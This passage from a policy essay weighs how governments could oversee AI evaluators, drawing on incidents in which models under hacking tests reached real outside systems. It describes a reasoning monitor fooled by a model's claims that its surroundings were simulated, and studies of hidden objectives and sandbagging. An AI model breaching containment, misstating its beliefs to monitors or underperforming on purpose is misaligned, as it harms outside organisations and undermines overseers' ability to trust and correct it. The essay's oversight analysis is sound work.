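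The official would also need to know what counts as wrong. In a hacking test, the model is supposed to attack computers. Irregular says that ordinary monitoring tools therefore flag most of what the model does, and that its own incidents often came after hundreds of steps. The test's designer can tell an allowed target from a forbidden one far more easily than a visiting official can, so the evaluator would make most of the real decisions, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

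Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec criticised Irregular's explanation, telling The Record that monitoring was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Irregular's problem is real when a test uses the internet, because somebody must then judge each connection. But its tests for Anthropic and OpenAI should have had no internet connection, so an alarm for any traffic leaving the environment would have been enough, even if it could not detect whether the traffic was an attack.

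Software can watch every run, and Anthropic tested several of its monitors on its own incidents. In a September analysis, Anthropic reported that its new monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident with the malicious package because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. The monitors that succeeded had an easier test than they will face in future, since Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like.

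Other records may be unreliable too. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined after that attack were spoofed. An official who relied on transcripts alone could be misled even if the evaluator was honest.

For most tests, a government would learn more from a live copy of the network traffic than from an official in the room. Neither the evaluator's staff nor the model should be able to edit the copy. One trained official could then cover many tests and ask about any unexpected connection. AISI's experience supports this, since network traffic revealed its incident.

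### Blind tests of evaluators

The AI equivalent of a covert test is to give a team a model with a known fault and see whether the team finds it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automated graders used in training, would score highly, even where those scores were wrong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the fault was.

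Three of the teams could examine the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke the behaviour, and using tools that pick out concepts inside the model. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

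This is useful evidence that access matters, but there were only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with less access would have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The teams also differed in their members and methods. They knew they were taking part in an exercise, so the result is better evidence of their skill than of the care they would take on a routine job.

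Later exercises have been less encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by researchers at AISI and elsewhere, describes a game in which one team trained five models, some of which deliberately performed below their ability, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Training the models further on a correct example brought out their full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything.

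*AuditBench* (2026) moved from a single exercise to a reusable set of tests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and had an AI investigator look for the behaviours. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them. A government that used planted faults to grade evaluators would therefore need to vary how it planted them, or it might reward teams for spotting the traces of one kind of training.

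None of these exercises tested a team during paid work that a government relied on. To do that, an agency would have to mix a doctored model in with real ones. The developer would need to cooperate, because few governments could train a convincing copy, and the team could not have any way to compare the copy with the public version. Such tests would be expensive, so an agency could not run many.

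Testing how well a team contains and monitors models would be much cheaper. An agency could insert an invented record of a break-in among the real ones and measure how long the team took to report it, much as TSA adds fictional threat images to X-ray screens. The agency could also open a harmless connection from the test environment to a computer it controls and see whether the team noticed before the first run. Such tests would suit the repetitive parts of the work and could be run often enough to give a reasonably precise score. They would not measure whether the team could find an unknown fault in a model.

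### Penalties

Irregular's customers do not seem to have publicly penalized it. Anthropic thanked it for its help with the investigation, and OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing their partnership. This may be sensible, since Irregular cooperated and the developers shared the blame. The developers may also have had few alternatives, as not many companies can build realistic hacking tests for the most capable models. TSA has a similar difficulty when one company screens at many airports.

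Relying on one evaluator also spread a single mistake across the industry. A government that hires evaluators could limit how much work it gives each one, which would contain the damage and keep rivals in business. But more organisations would then hold powerful models without safeguards.

The companies whose systems the models entered had the most to complain about. They were not party to the contracts and had not agreed to take part in a test. The Record noted that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, but that it was unclear whether any authority had begun an investigation. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta, the developer, to ask about its containment and how it had authorised weaker safeguards for the test, although Meta said the misconfiguration was Irregular's.

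Severe penalties for every breach could make matters worse. An evaluator that expects to lose its business may decide not to look through old transcripts, and nobody else was likely to find these incidents. A better rule would treat a mistake leniently if the evaluator reports it promptly and severely if the evaluator hides it. The rule would need separate deadlines for telling the affected organisations and the government. It should also apply to developers. Under it, Google would have had to report its incidents in the summer even though its model stopped.

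A fine is a weaker penalty for a public institute, because the money moves from one part of the government to another. AISI could lose more if developers stopped trusting it and no longer gave it models without filters. Its prompt disclosure may have helped it avoid that. OpenAI thanked the institute for sharing the details.

### Sending a second team

A second team can check the first team's results, and sometimes the prospect of a check is enough to reveal a mistake. Anthropic found its fourth incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had used an AI agent to pick out likely tests and had overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

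Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had repeated parts of the tests with altered evidence and concluded that the models had ignored signs that their targets were real. It said it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but a government should not count on every developer to revise its own account. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

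The benefit of a second team depends on how different its methods are. In the earlier example, a clean report from a team that finds 70 per cent of serious problems reduced the chance of one from 20 to about 7 per cent. If a second team is equally good and works independently, two clean reports reduce it to

(0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 2 per cent.

If the second team uses the same methods and misses whatever the first one missed, the chance stays at 7 per cent. Four developers in effect repeated each other's tests in Irregular's environment, and the repetition did not reveal the open connection.

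Governments have tried independent repetition on a small scale. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests on the same version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. Two governments can share the cost in this way, and neither has a commercial reason to agree with the other.

The effort required varies a great deal with the depth of the work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight because they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing. By contrast, METR took 11 weeks to investigate how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, according to The Indian Express'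 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Reviewers who only read documents can find a weak argument with fairly little effort, but they would probably miss an open connection that the documents don't mention.

The second team also adds less than the first. In the example, the first team finds 70 per cent of serious problems, and an independent second team raises this to 91 per cent but roughly doubles the price. That could be well worth the expense for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but not for every routine update.

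An agency could repeat a random fifth of its evaluations, which would increase its costs by about 20 per cent. Evaluators would not know in advance which jobs the agency would repeat, so they would have a reason to do all of them properly. But the agency should be careful about punishing a team when a second team finds something new, because even a careful team in the example misses a problem 30 per cent of the time. The agency would have to check the first team's records to see whether the team had skipped a step or been unlucky.

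Repeating a test also creates risks that do not arise at a checkpoint. Each new round of hacking tests gives a model without safeguards another chance to reach outsiders, and each new team is another organisation that thieves can target. Evaluators already face this threat. After the theft of a single access key, METR (2026) had a security consultant check separately for any further compromise. For the most dangerous tests, a government may do better to have the second team inspect the environment before the first run and the network records afterwards, and to repeat the test only when those checks leave a serious doubt.
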